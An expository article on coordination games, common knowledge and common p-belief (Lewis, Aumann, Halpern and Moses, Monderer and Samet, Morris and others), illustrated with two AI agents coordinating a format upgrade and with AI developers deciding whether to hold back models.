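# Approximate common knowledge and coordination between AI agents and between AI developers

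## Coordination games and beliefs about other agents' beliefs

A coordination game is a situation in which each player's best action depends on the others choosing a matching action, so more than one outcome can be stable. Examples include drivers choosing a side of the road and two friends who want to meet but have not settled on a place. Each player needs to be confident enough that the others will choose the matching action, and the others' choices depend on what they believe about everyone else. This problem arises among AI agents, which now often work in teams, and among the companies and states that develop AI, which may each be ready to take a burdensome precaution only if their rivals take it too.

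### The Act/Wait game

Suppose one AI agent maintains a program that sends records, and another maintains the program that receives them. A new, faster record format is available. If both agents switch to it at midnight, both gain. If only one switches, the service breaks because the formats no longer match, and the agent that switched has to undo its work and make the repairs. The new format may also contain a fault, in which case switching is a mistake whatever the other agent does. Neither agent sees the other's choice before making its own.

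Call switching Act and staying with the old version Wait. Wait pays 0. Act pays a gain A if conditions are good (the new version works) and the other agent also acts; otherwise it costs B. An agent that puts probability p on success, meaning good conditions and the other acting too, expects pA − (1 − p)B from acting. That is at least 0 when

p ≥ B/(A + B).

The right-hand side is the required confidence, q, which is the lowest probability of success at which acting is worth the risk. Two versions of the game with different stakes have very different values of q.

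| | Payoff if conditions are good and the other acts | Payoff otherwise | Required confidence q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, low-risk version (A = 3, B = 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Act, high-risk version (A = 1, B = 3) | 1 | −3 | 0.75 |
| Wait, either version | 0 | 0 | – |

The threshold q applies to the overall probability of success, so doubts about the new version and doubts about the other agent both count against acting. An agent that is 90% sure the new version works, and 80% sure the other agent will act if it works, has a 72% chance of success. That is well above the threshold in the low-risk case and slightly below it in the high-risk case.

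The philosopher David Lewis reasoned in the same way in *Convention* (1969). A player who is completely confident that the others will do their part has a decisive reason to do his, but a less confident player must weigh what he gains if they do against what he loses if they don't. In Lewis's simplest example, matching pays 1 and failing to match pays 0, so confidence above 0.5 is enough. In another, matching on the first option pays 3 but choosing it alone pays −26, and a player needs confidence above 0.9. Lewis measured how hard an outcome is to reach by how strongly players must expect the others to do their part, since weak expectations are easier to produce than strong ones.

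### Two outcomes that sustain themselves

Now suppose both agents know that the new version works. If each expects the other to act, acting yields A and waiting yields nothing, so both act. If each expects the other to wait, acting alone loses B, so both wait. Either expectation gives each agent a reason to behave as the other expects. Rousseau's stag hunt has this structure: hunters eat well if all of them stay with the stag, but a single deserter spoils the hunt for the rest. Lewis points out that hunters who always go off separately after rabbits are also following a convention, though a poor one; nothing in the game itself leads them to abandon it.

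Game theorists compare the two outcomes in two ways. The payoff-dominant outcome is the self-sustaining one that is best for every player. Here that is "all act" in both versions, since A is greater than 0. The risk-dominant outcome is the one whose action is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to act or wait. At those odds, the expected payoff from acting is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 in the low-risk version and (1 − 3)/2 = −1 in the high-risk version. So "all act" is risk-dominant in the low-risk version and "all wait" is in the high-risk one. In general, acting is risk-dominant exactly when q is below one half. The high-risk version is troublesome because a player with no information about what the other will do would wait, even though everyone would prefer "all act".

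The confidence an agent needs before acting depends on who bears the loss as well as on its size. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) uses payoffs of the Act/Wait kind, with A = 1 and B equal to a large number M, so the required confidence is M/(M + 1), which is close to certainty. The paper then makes a player who waits while the other acts lose M too. This lowers the required confidence to M/(2M + 1), which is below one half however large M is. With the high-risk numbers, it drops from 0.75 to 3/7, about 0.43, and acting becomes risk-dominant. A service whose failure hurts both agents equally is therefore easier to upgrade than one where the agent that moved alone takes the blame and has to make the repairs.

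Coordination is also harder with more players. If ten agents must all switch and they choose independently, each must expect each of the other nine to switch with a probability of at least 0.86 in the low-risk version and 0.97 in the high-risk one. The required probability is lower if the agents tend to act or wait together, for example because they all read the same instruction. Lewis gives an extreme example in which favourable stakes don't help much because everyone has to take part. A millionaire offers to split his fortune equally among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10, and will keep whatever arrives if even one does not. Lewis is practically certain that the millionaire would never have to pay, and would keep his own $10. If the fortune is exactly a million dollars, each man stands to gain $990 or lose $10, so he needs only a 1% chance that the other 999 all send their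 money. But if they choose independently, even a 1% chance requires each of them to send it with a probability of about 0.995.

### Beliefs about beliefs

In the high-risk version, agent 1 should act only if it thinks success is at least 75% likely, and success depends on agent 2 acting. Agent 2 is in the same position, so agent 1 has to estimate agent 2's estimate of what agent 1 will do. Agent 2's estimate in turn depends on what it thinks agent 1 expects agent 2 to do, and so on. Lewis describes this as each player replicating the other's reasoning, including the other's replication of his own.

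Lewis numbers the layers of expectation. A first-order expectation is an ordinary one, such as expecting thunder. A second-order expectation is about someone else's first-order expectation, such as my expecting you to expect thunder. The number of possible expectations grows quickly in a group. With m agents, each can hold (m − 1)ⁿ different expectations of order n about a single matter. With ten agents, each can hold 729 third-order expectations.

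Lewis thought that people rarely hold expectations beyond about the fourth order, and that any ordinary situation that justifies a high-order expectation also justifies the low-order ones directly. If you and I have just agreed in person to meet, I have good reason to expect you there without working through your reasoning about mine. Higher-order expectations still matter when they discourage coordination. For example, an agent that is sure of the facts has a reason to wait if it suspects that the other agent doubts its resolve.

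### Private, shared and common knowledge

Three terms describe how far a fact has spread through a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor is going to be late, which can be extended to illustrate all three.

- **Private knowledge** is what one player knows and the others do not. The instructor sends a message to one student only.
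- **Shared knowledge of depth n** means that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on for n levels and no further. If the instructor writes to each student separately, and each thinks she may be the only one told, the knowledge has depth 1.
- **Common knowledge** is shared knowledge of every finite depth. One student says in front of the whole class that the instructor will be late, and everybody sees everybody else hear it.

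The students learn something about one another from the announcement, but nothing new about the instructor. A puzzle in the same encyclopedia entry shows how such knowledge can change what people do. In its simplest interesting case, two diners both have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. Both therefore know that at least one face is messy. The cook announces this, then rings a bell repeatedly until anyone who is messy has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each diner then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce, realized they were the messy one and wiped their face. At the second ring, both wipe their faces. Neither could have worked this out without the cook's remark, even though both already knew that at least one face was messy.

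*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives a test for common knowledge that avoids checking infinitely many levels. The test starts from the true state of the world, steps to any state that some person cannot tell apart from it, and repeats from there. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state reachable this way. In the diners' case, the true state is "both messy". Before the cook speaks, the first diner cannot rule out "only the second is messy". In that state, the second diner could not rule out "neither is messy". The fact that at least one diner is messy fails there, so it is not common knowledge, though both diners know it. The cook's remark removes the second step, because a messy diner who saw a clean face opposite would now know whose face the cook meant.

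Lewis and Aumann, who arrived at the concept of common knowledge separately, get most of the credit for it. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, note that Lewis is usually credited with the first formulation, but that mainstream game theory adopted the idea only after other theorists had later formulated it independently. Aumann's everyday example is two people who are both present at an event and see each other there. Lewis also started from a public event, one that gives everyone reason to believe a fact and reason to believe that everyone else has the same evidence. Because his version concerns reasons for belief, finite minds need not think infinitely many thoughts. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, since what people share in this way may not be knowledge or even true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, AI agents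 that all trust the same mistaken status page could coordinate on a broken upgrade.

Full common knowledge also seems to be a stronger condition than the value of q requires. An agent in the low-risk version needs only a 25% chance of success, not certainty at every level. Common p-belief, a weaker notion from game theory, replaces knowledge with belief of probability at least p.

### Facts, plan and willingness

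Even with full common knowledge that the new version works, the two agents would not know what to do from that alone, because "all act" and "all wait" would both still be equilibria. Besides facts, players may need to share a plan and some assurance that the others are willing to carry it out.

A plan picks out one set of matching actions from several that would work. Lewis's example comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back at once, or both waited, they stayed disconnected. Residents settled on a rule that the original caller rings back, though the opposite rule would have worked almost as well. Players can get a plan from explicit agreement, from precedent, or from a focal point, which is an option they choose because it stands out to all of them. Precedent can be ambiguous. If I called you yesterday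 and rang back when the line went dead, and today you called me, then "do what we did last time" could mean that I ring back again or that you do, as the original caller. Two agents that consult the log of an earlier upgrade can face the same ambiguity.

Even if both agents know that the new version works and that the switch is at midnight, each may still wait because it doubts that the other will go through with the switch. Lewis thought that exchanging intentions would often be enough, even if each party stayed free to change its mind, because it would then be in everyone's interest to do what the others expect. This seems somewhat optimistic for the Act/Wait game, where an agent that means to wait gets 0 whatever the other does. It loses nothing by announcing that it will act, so the other agent has to decide how far to trust the announcement.

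A binding promise changes the payoffs. If an agent loses F by waiting after it promised to act, its required confidence falls from B/(A + B) to (B − F)/(A + B). In the high-risk version, a penalty of 1 lowers it from 0.75 to 0.5. A penalty above 3 makes the agent act whatever it expects the other to do, even if that means switching to a version it believes is faulty. Lewis held that promises this strong remove the coordination problem rather than solve it.

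How much of this a group needs depends on what kind of agents its members are. Morris and Shin argue that coordination is much easier for agents that follow the rules given to them, like the processors in a distributed computer system, than for strategic agents, which choose in their own interest at the time. AI agents can be of either kind. If one operator writes the instructions for both ends of the service, it can settle the plan in advance, along with much of the agents' willingness to carry it out, as far as they follow instructions. Agents that work for different owners, with different losses if the service breaks, are closer to the strategic case.

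Companies and states that develop AI are strategic players. For them, Act might mean holding back a model until it passes a demanding safety test. A developer that does this gains if its rivals do the same and loses ground if they don't. Each developer has private information about its own systems and knows that its rivals have private information about theirs. The Act/Wait game fits developers only if each would prefer to hold back when confident that its rivals will. If a developer is better off cheating whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma, more shared belief does not make restraint worthwhile.

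## Why exact common knowledge is out of reach when messages can be lost or delayed

The students in the classroom gained common knowledge from an announcement they all heard together. AI agents on different machines, like companies in different countries, can often communicate only by message, and messages take time and sometimes get lost. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists used a story about two generals to work out how this affects common knowledge.

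### The coordinated attack

Two divisions of an army are on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. If both attack at the same moment, they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or be captured. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, suppose that on this night the messenger always gets through, and ask how long the generals will need to arrange an attack.

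The two generals can never reach common knowledge of the plan by sending messages that might be lost. General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and General B receives it. A doesn't know that it arrived, and B would not attack without it, so A wants a reply before attacking. B sends one but can't tell whether it arrives, and knows that A won't attack without it. So B wants an acknowledgement of the reply, and so on. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge, and the sender of the latest message never knows whether it arrived.

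The same is true of any protocol, meaning any fixed rule that determines what each general sends and whether he attacks, based on what he has seen so far. Suppose that under some protocol neither general ever attacks alone, and neither attacks if no message gets through. The proof is by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack.

1. With no deliveries, there is no attack, by assumption.
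2. Suppose that no attack can happen after k deliveries or fewer, but that one happens after k + 1. Now imagine that the last of these messages had gone missing, along with anything sent to its sender afterwards. The sender would have seen exactly the same things, and so would still attack.
3. Since nobody attacks alone, the other general would attack too. That would be an attack after only k deliveries, which contradicts the supposition.

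So no number of delivered messages is enough. If a protocol never leaves a general to attack alone, then nobody ever attacks under it. Halpern and Moses prove this for deterministic protocols and write that their results extend to randomized ones.

The proof works like Aumann's test for common knowledge. Suppose ten messages arrived one night. The sender of the tenth can't tell that night from one on which only nine arrived, the sender of the ninth can't tell a night with nine from a night with eight, and so on, until the tenth step reaches a night on which none arrived. Anything that is common knowledge on the night with ten messages must therefore also be common knowledge on the night with none. Halpern and Moses conclude that messages sent over a channel like this can't make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them.

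In the diners' puzzle, k messy diners can work out that they are messy from shared knowledge of depth k. The generals can reach any finite depth if enough messages arrive, but no finite depth is enough for a guaranteed joint attack. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) points out that for agents with finitely many internal states, common knowledge amounts to shared knowledge of some large finite depth. Generals with finitely many states couldn't reach that depth either, so the infinite number of levels in common knowledge isn't what prevents a guaranteed attack.

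The assumption about silence matters. If the generals had agreed beforehand to attack at dawn whatever happened, they would not need a messenger. But the same proof, with "attack" and "stay" swapped, shows that neither could then safely call the attack off. The two agents changing their record format would have this problem if they had a standing instruction to switch at midnight. If one found a fault at eleven, no exchange of unreliable messages could guarantee that both would cancel together.

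### A guarantee and a good chance

No protocol under which the generals sometimes attack can guarantee that neither attacks alone. Halpern and Moses also prove that, even if the generals don't have to attack at the same time, such a protocol can't guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will.

A high chance of success is much easier to get if messages are likely enough to arrive. Suppose each messenger gets through with probability 0.9, independently of the others. General A sends three messengers, then attacks at dawn without waiting for a reply, and B attacks if at least one messenger arrives. A attacks alone if all three fail, which has probability 0.1³, or 0.001.

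In the high-risk version of the Act/Wait game, where the required confidence is 0.75, one messenger would be enough. Suppose A sends the messenger only when conditions are good, and then always acts. When A knows that conditions are good, its chance of success is 0.9, and B can be sure of success once the message arrives. This works because A doesn't require a reply before acting. In the electronic mail game, where the players' machines send replies automatically, strategic players may fail to act even after many messages have arrived.

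### Certain delivery at an uncertain time

Even messages that always arrive may fail to produce common knowledge. If a fact is common knowledge in a group, everyone in the group knows that it is, so one member can't know this while another doesn't. Halpern and Moses infer that when a fact becomes common knowledge, every member's observations must change at the same instant. Uncertainty about delivery times can make this simultaneous change impossible.

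*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) gives the example of a message that takes either one or two seconds to arrive. The receiver doesn't know when the sender sent it. The table shows when each level of knowledge begins, in seconds after sending.

| | If delivery takes 1 second | If delivery takes 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver knows the content | 1 | 2 |
| The sender knows that the receiver knows it | 2 | 2 |
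| The receiver knows that the sender knows this | 2 | 3 |
| The sender knows that the receiver knows this | 3 | 3 |
| The receiver knows that the sender knows this | 3 | 4 |
| The sender knows that the receiver knows this | 4 | 4 |

Two seconds after sending the message, the sender is sure that it has arrived. The receiver doesn't know whether delivery took one second or two. If it took one, the sender isn't sure yet, so the receiver waits one more second before concluding that the sender is sure. Because delivery may have taken two seconds, the sender can't count on the receiver having reached that conclusion until three seconds after sending. Each further pair of levels takes another second. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the sender and receiver would never reach it, even if the uncertainty were a nanosecond and each pair took only a nanosecond.

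A delay of known length doesn't prevent common knowledge. If both parties knew that delivery always took exactly two seconds, the content would be common knowledge after two seconds. A dated message and a shared clock would also remove the difficulty, but sending more messages would not. Suppose the two parties write back and forth, and messages take one second in one direction and two in the other. Both see a three-second round trip whichever direction is slower, so they can't find out which it is. Gonczarowski and Moses show that nothing new ever becomes common knowledge in such an exchange.

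Real networks always have some uncertainty of this kind, and so do human ears and brains. Taken literally, the result means that no new idea from a video meeting is common knowledge when the meeting ends, and that shaking hands on a deal doesn't make it common knowledge. Economists have called the result a paradox because people and computers still reach agreements all the time.

One answer is that a simplified model, in which everyone hears a message at once, is often good enough. Fagin and colleagues test this on a version of the diners' puzzle in which children with muddy foreheads hear an announcement from their father. Suppose each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and process it. Strictly speaking, the announcement never becomes common knowledge. The children can still answer every question correctly by following the rule they would use if they had all heard him at once.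 The simplified model would mislead only if the children also had to answer simultaneously.

### Weaker kinds of common knowledge

Another option is to aim for less coordination, which requires less knowledge. Halpern and Moses define three weaker forms of common knowledge. In each, everyone comes to know both the fact and that the group shares this state of knowledge, but not necessarily at the same instant.

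| Notion | When each party knows | Coordination it supports | Messages that can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | Within an interval of length ε | All act within ε of one another | Reach everyone within ε of one another |
| Eventual common knowledge | At some time | If one acts, all act sooner or later | Always arrive, after any delay |
| Timestamped common knowledge | When the party's own clock reads T | All act when their own clocks read T | Reach everyone before their clocks read T |

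For example, if messages always arrive within ε, General A can send "attack" and attack immediately, while B attacks when the message arrives, so the two attacks are at most ε apart. The agents changing their record format could do the same if the service can tolerate a short mismatch. Halpern and Moses give a similar example from databases, in which different sites usually record a transaction at slightly different times and their records may disagree in between.

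With timestamped common knowledge, how close together in time the agents act depends on their clocks. If the clocks are guaranteed to show the same time, timestamped common knowledge is the same as ordinary common knowledge at time T. If they are guaranteed to be within ε of each other, it implies ε-common knowledge. The "clock" can also be a count of steps, so that each agent acts at the end of step 2, for example, even if the agents get there at different times.

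Even eventual common knowledge requires reliable delivery. If the generals' messengers kept arriving forever, the generals would reach every finite level of knowledge in turn. But they would never have eventual common knowledge that A favours attacking, because at no point could either of them rule out that all later messengers would fail. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that if a fact would never become ε-common or eventual common knowledge with no messages delivered, then no run of successful deliveries over an unreliable channel can make it so.

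### Knowledge tied to each party's own event

Gonczarowski and Moses change the definition of common knowledge, which ordinarily concerns what everyone knows at a single moment. Their definition assigns each party an event it is sure to notice, such as sending or receiving a message, and concerns what each party knows when its own event happens.

In this sense, a fact can be common knowledge between a sender when she sends a message and a receiver when he receives it. When she sends it, she must know the fact, and know that he will receive the message and will know the fact when he does. When he receives it, he must know that she knew all this when she sent it, and so on to any depth. The two moments can be far apart, as when a carrier pigeon takes seven to eight hours to deliver a note.

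One application of the definition involves two generals who want to attack at sundown if conditions are right. Each must start preparing at least an hour before sundown. They want to avoid preparing without attacking, attacking alone, and attacking in bad conditions. Around noon, General A learns whether conditions will be right and sends an emissary to tell General B. The emissary is certain to arrive, but may take from one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, and they can recognize only sunrise, noon and sundown.

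Under the ordinary definition, the good news doesn't become common knowledge before sundown, and by then it is too late to prepare. Under the new definition, it is common knowledge between A when she sends the emissary and B when he receives the message. As the emissary leaves, A knows that B will hear in time and that he will then know she sent word and expected him to hear. If the news is good, A can therefore start preparing at once and B can start when the emissary arrives, and neither would gain by doing anything else.

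This works because sending and receiving the message co-occur, meaning that in every possible course of events, either both happen or neither does. Suppose A sends the message only if conditions are good. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that sending and receiving it then make the good conditions common knowledge, in their sense, if and only if the two events co-occur. This holds however long the delay is, though the generals still need the news before their deadline.

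If the enemy might capture the emissary, A could send word without B ever receiving it, so the events would no longer co-occur. Using A's receipt of a reply as her event wouldn't help, because B might receive the message and send a reply that never arrived. More generally, "A attacks" and "B attacks" would co-occur under any protocol that prevented either from attacking alone, but the induction proof shows that under any such protocol neither ever attacks. Gonczarowski and Moses do not consider this a flaw in their definition. The usual consequences of common knowledge also fail when messages can go missing, so in their view a notion that still held in that case should not be called common knowledge.

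### Whether this solves the problem

The idea partly refines older ones. Co-occurrence closely matches what Fagin and colleagues had called eventual coordination, in which, if any event in a set happens, all of them happen at some time. *Timely Common Knowledge* (2013) describes earlier work on agents that act at precise time differences from each other. That work led to a version of common knowledge that considers each agent at a different, prespecified time.

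Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) independently developed a related notion in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, based on what each agent believes when it acts. In their example, General Y sets traps to block the enemy's retreat, leaves a soldier to tell General Z about them, and moves on. At 11:30 the next morning, Y hears a false report that Z has been captured. Z arrives at noon, learns of the enemy and the traps, and attacks successfully. The generals never believed in the plan at the same time, because Z didn't know that the enemy was there until noon, and from 11:30 Y thought that Z would never come. But each believed in the plan when carrying out their own part.

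Gonczarowski and Moses show that their version of common knowledge can serve many of the same purposes as the original. They use it to recover Aumann's theorem that two people who start from the same prior probabilities can't have common knowledge that they now assign different probabilities to the same event. No finite depth of shared knowledge is enough to guarantee this result.

They also study a family of attack games in which a failed attack is infinitely costly. In the best equilibrium, each player attacks as soon as it is common knowledge, in their sense, that conditions are good and that both players can still act in time. In one of these games, A must attack by period 49, but her messages take at least 50 periods to arrive. At A's deadline, B still knows nothing about the conditions, yet the attack succeeds whenever they are good, so the players don't need even one level of shared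 knowledge when A commits herself.

Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, instead accepts that some of the arguments against common knowledge among ordinary people are sound. On this view, common knowledge belongs to ideally rational people who are different in kind from us, and theorizing about them doesn't predict our behaviour. This saves the theory but makes it less useful for working out whether two actual agents will switch at midnight.

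When messages are delayed, the new definition seems to resolve most of the paradox. Halpern and Moses's theorem still holds, but many joint tasks don't need the simultaneity that it rules out. Friedenberg and Halpern note that the tasks that do need it still require ordinary common belief. When messages can be lost, the original obstacle remains, and agents have to rely on a good chance of success. Gonczarowski and Moses note that when a failed attack causes only a finite loss, a version of their result holds in which common p-belief replaces common knowledge and is tied to each party's own event in the same way.

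## Common p-belief and how much of it coordination needs

General A's messenger has a 90% chance of reaching General B. If the messenger arrives, B knows that conditions are good, and A is 90% sure that B knows. The generals don't have common knowledge, but they have a weaker form of shared belief. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) showed that this weaker form can often substitute for common knowledge.

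### Two definitions of common p-belief

An agent p-believes an event if it assigns the event a probability of at least p, given everything it has observed. Formally, an event E is a set of possible states of the world, such as all those in which the new version works. The p-belief operator Bᵢᵖ maps E to another event, Bᵢᵖ(E), the set of states in which agent i p-believes E. Applying agent 2's operator to B₁ᵖ(E) gives the event that agent 2 p-believes that agent 1 p-believes E.

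E is common p-belief if everything on this endless list is true:

1. Everyone p-believes E.
2. Everyone p-believes that item 1 is true.
3. Everyone p-believes that item 2 is true, and so on.

With p = 1, this is essentially common knowledge. With p = 0.9, the generals' belief can stay at 0.9 or above at every level, whereas it would fall to 0.81 at the second level and 0.73 at the third if their doubts multiplied. Suppose that B thinks good conditions unlikely if he hears nothing. Then item 1 is true exactly when conditions are good and the messenger gets through. If the messenger does get through, B is certain of item 1 and A is 90% sure of it, so item 2 is true as well. Item 3 follows in the same way, because A's only doubt at every level is whether the messenger got through.

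Monderer and Samet also define common p-belief using p-evident events. An event is p-evident if everyone p-believes it whenever it happens. For example, "conditions are good and the messenger gets through" is 0.9-evident. An event E is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened and everyone p-believes E whenever that p-evident event happens.

The two definitions are equivalent, and *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) extends the proof to agents whose observations can vary continuously. Suppose a p-evident event F has happened, and that whenever F happens, everyone p-believes E (item 1). Since everyone p-believes F, everyone also p-believes item 1, which gives item 2, and so on down the list. Conversely, consider the event that the whole list is true. Each item implies the one before, because agents know their own beliefs. An agent that gives every item a probability of at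 least p must therefore give the whole list a probability of at least p. So "the whole list is true" is a p-evident event.

Finite agents can check the second definition because it needs only one suitable event and each agent's probability for that event given what the agent has seen. For the generals, those probabilities are 0.9 for A and 1 for B, and neither general has to consider item 17.

### The exact condition in the Act/Wait game

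To act in the Act/Wait game, an agent must q-believe the joint event that conditions are good and the other agent acts. Suppose both agents follow rules that satisfy this condition. Whenever both act, each knows that it is acting and q-believes that the other is too, so the event that both act is q-evident. Each agent also q-believes that conditions are good. So if both agents act in equilibrium, it must be common q-belief that conditions are good.

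Common q-belief isn't quite enough to make acting worthwhile, though, because doubts about the new version and doubts about the other agent both lower the chance of success. The exact condition is stricter: everyone q-believes that conditions are good, everyone q-believes both that conditions are good and that the previous statement is true, and so on. Morris (1999) discusses this condition as "repeated common p-belief" in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*. If two events each have probability at least p, both happen with probability at least 2p − 1. Common p-belief is therefore always enough if p is at least (1 + q)/2, which is 0.625 in the low-risk version and 0.875 in the high-risk one.

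The difference disappears if each agent knows its own part. Suppose the new version works if both ends of the service work, and each agent can test its own end but not the other's. An agent whose end is faulty will wait, so an agent whose own end works can be sure the new version works if the other agent acts. *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama 2015) shows that, in the equilibrium where the agents act most often, both act exactly when "both ends work" is common q-belief. Morris proves that they can't both act in any other state if they repeatedly rule out strategies that could never be best.

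As with common knowledge, "all wait" is still an equilibrium too, so the agents also need a plan.

### Monderer and Samet's theorem

The same reasoning applies to other games. An equilibrium is strict if any player who changed their action alone would do worse. Monderer and Samet's theorem implies that if a game has a strict equilibrium when everybody's payoffs are common knowledge, then players can still play it with probability close to 1 in some equilibrium when, with probability close to 1, the payoffs are only common p-belief, for p close to 1.

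Oyama's version of the proof starts from the fact that, in a strict equilibrium, there is some p below 1 such that each player's action is still best as long as they assign probability at least p to the others playing their parts. The proof then requires all players to take their equilibrium actions whenever the original payoffs are common p-belief, and lets them choose freely otherwise. No player gains by breaking this requirement, because common p-belief is p-evident, so each player assigns probability at least p to the others facing the same requirement.

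*Refinements and higher-order beliefs* (Kajii and Morris, 2020) shows a converse. Suppose the original payoffs become more and more likely, but for some p below 1, the probability that they are common p-belief doesn't approach 1. Then some game has a strict equilibrium that does not survive. Protecting strict equilibria in all games at once therefore requires common p-belief with p near 1. A single game may need much less, as the low-risk version does.

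### Why long chains of belief can fall short

Iterated p-belief is an alternative to common p-belief. Morris calls an event iterated p-belief if every chain of the form "I believe that you believe that I believe" between two agents, however long, holds with a probability of at least p at each link. He shows that this condition is weaker than common p-belief using an example with six equally likely states. The example is applied here to the agents changing their record format.

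| True state | Does the new version work? | States agent 1 considers possible | States agent 2 considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1, 2 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 2 | Yes | 1, 2 | 2, 5, 6 |
| 3 | Yes | 3 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 4 | No | 4 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 5 | No | 5, 6 | 2, 5, 6 |
| 6 | No | 5, 6 | 2, 5, 6 |

Suppose the true state is 3 and p is 0.6. Agent 1 knows that the new version works, and agent 2 gives this a probability of 2/3. Agent 2 also gives a probability of 2/3 to agent 1 believing that the version works, since agent 1 believes this in states 1 and 3 of the three states agent 2 considers possible. Agent 1 is certain that agent 2 believes the version works. Agent 2 gives a probability of 2/3 to agent 1 believing that agent 2 believes this, which happens in states 3 and 4. Longer chains lead back to the same sets of states, so chains of any length hold.

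It is still not common 0.6-belief that the new version works. Agent 2 gives probability 2/3 to "agent 1 believes that it works" and 2/3 to "agent 1 believes that I believe that it works", but both are true only in state 3, which has probability 1/3. Common p-belief requires agents to believe that such statements are all true together, so the third item on the list fails.

With A = 2 and B = 3, the required confidence is 0.6, and both agents always wait, even though every chain holds in state 3. In states 1 and 2, agent 1 is sure that the new version works. But in state 2, agent 2 thinks that it probably doesn't, and waits. Agent 1 therefore has at most a 50% chance of success, and waits too. As a result, when agent 2 sees that the state is 1, 3 or 4, it can succeed only in state 3, so it waits. Agent 1 then has no partner in state 3, so it waits there as well.

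If the stakes were equal and the required confidence were 0.5, both agents could act in states 1 and 3, which together form a 0.5-evident event.

Stronger links don't always help. Morris shows that for any p below 1 and any r above one half, with r no greater than p, an event can be iterated p-belief almost always and yet never be common r-belief. The gap can't be this large with few states. For p = 0.999 and r = 0.501, Morris's construction has about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ states, although the proof only rules out fewer than nine. A real system is unlikely to look like the construction, but the six-state example suggests that smaller gaps can arise in ordinary circumstances. The number of levels of "I know that you know" that a protocol reaches is therefore a poor guide to whether its users can coordinate.

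Iterated belief does matter when two agents repeatedly change their rules, each responding to the other's previous rule. Morris finds that it then determines in which situations they both keep acting.

### How much is enough for two agents

An operator may know how often conditions are good without knowing what the agents believe about each other. Kajii and Morris (1995) show in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* that when two agents have the same required confidence r, and r is below one half, an event that is very likely must also be very likely to be common belief.

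Let F be an event in which each agent knows its own part, such as "both ends work". If r is below one half, the probability that F is common r-belief is at least

1 − (1 − P(F)) × (1 − r)/(1 − 2r).

If both ends work 99% of the time, this gives the following guarantees.

| Required confidence r | Factor (1 − r)/(1 − 2r) | Lowest probability that F is common r-belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.985 |
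| 0.40 | 3 | 0.970 |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.945 |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | 0.745 |
| 0.50 or more | – | No guarantee |

The factor measures how far doubt can spread from the 1% of cases in which an end is faulty. Suppose an agent drops out because it gives less than r to the other still taking part. More than 1 − r of the probability it is considering has then already been lost, and less than r is newly lost. So each unit of lost probability can take at most r/(1 − r) further units with it. It can do this only once, because it can only drive out the agent that hasn't yet dropped out. The new losses can cause more in turn, and the total is at most

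1 + r/(1 − r) + (r/(1 − r))² + … = (1 − r)/(1 − 2r).

With r = 0.25, each unit adds at most a third of a unit, so the original 1% grows to at most 1.5%. With r = 0.5, each unit can add another whole unit, so the spread has no limit.

In the low-risk version, some equilibrium has both agents acting at least 98.5% of the time, whatever they have observed about each other. The high-risk version has no such guarantee. It would have one if an agent that waited while the other acted shared the loss, because the required confidence would fall to 3/7. The factor would then be 4 and the guarantee 96%, as long as an agent with a faulty end still always waited.

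*Robustness to Incomplete Information* (Oyama, 2023) gives the formula for agents with different required confidences. These must add up to less than 1, and the factor is (1 − the lowest)/(1 − their sum). One agent can therefore need more than 0.5 if the other needs little enough. If they need 0.6 and 0.25, the factor is 5 and the guarantee is 95%. The same formula covers larger groups, where each agent's confidence is that all the others will do their part. Ten agents with equal requirements have a guarantee only if each needs less than 0.1, so even the low-risk version doesn't qualify.

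### Above one half

Another example from Morris shows what can go wrong when the agents need more confidence. The states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Agent 1's end is faulty only in state 0, which has a probability of 1%, and each later state is 99% as likely as the one before. Agent 2's end always works. Agent 1 can recognize state 0, but can't tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. Agent 2 can't tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on.

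Suppose both agents need a confidence of at least 0.5 to act. In state 1, agent 2 assigns slightly more than 50% probability to state 0, so it waits. If agent 1 sees that the state is 1 or 2, it assigns slightly more than 50% to state 1, where agent 2 waits, so agent 1 waits too. Agent 2 then waits in states 2 and 3, and the same reasoning makes both agents wait in every state. Although both ends work 99% of the time, the fact that they work is never common 0.5-belief. Unlimited automatic replies make coordination fail in the same way in the electronic mail game. If the agents needed a confidence of only 0.45, agent 2 would be confident enough to act in state 1, and the chain of reasoning would stop there.

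The agents would do better with less information. If neither had observed anything, each would be 99% sure that both ends worked. This would be common 0.99-belief, and both could act even in the high-risk version. Morris calls it striking that better information can reduce common p-belief.

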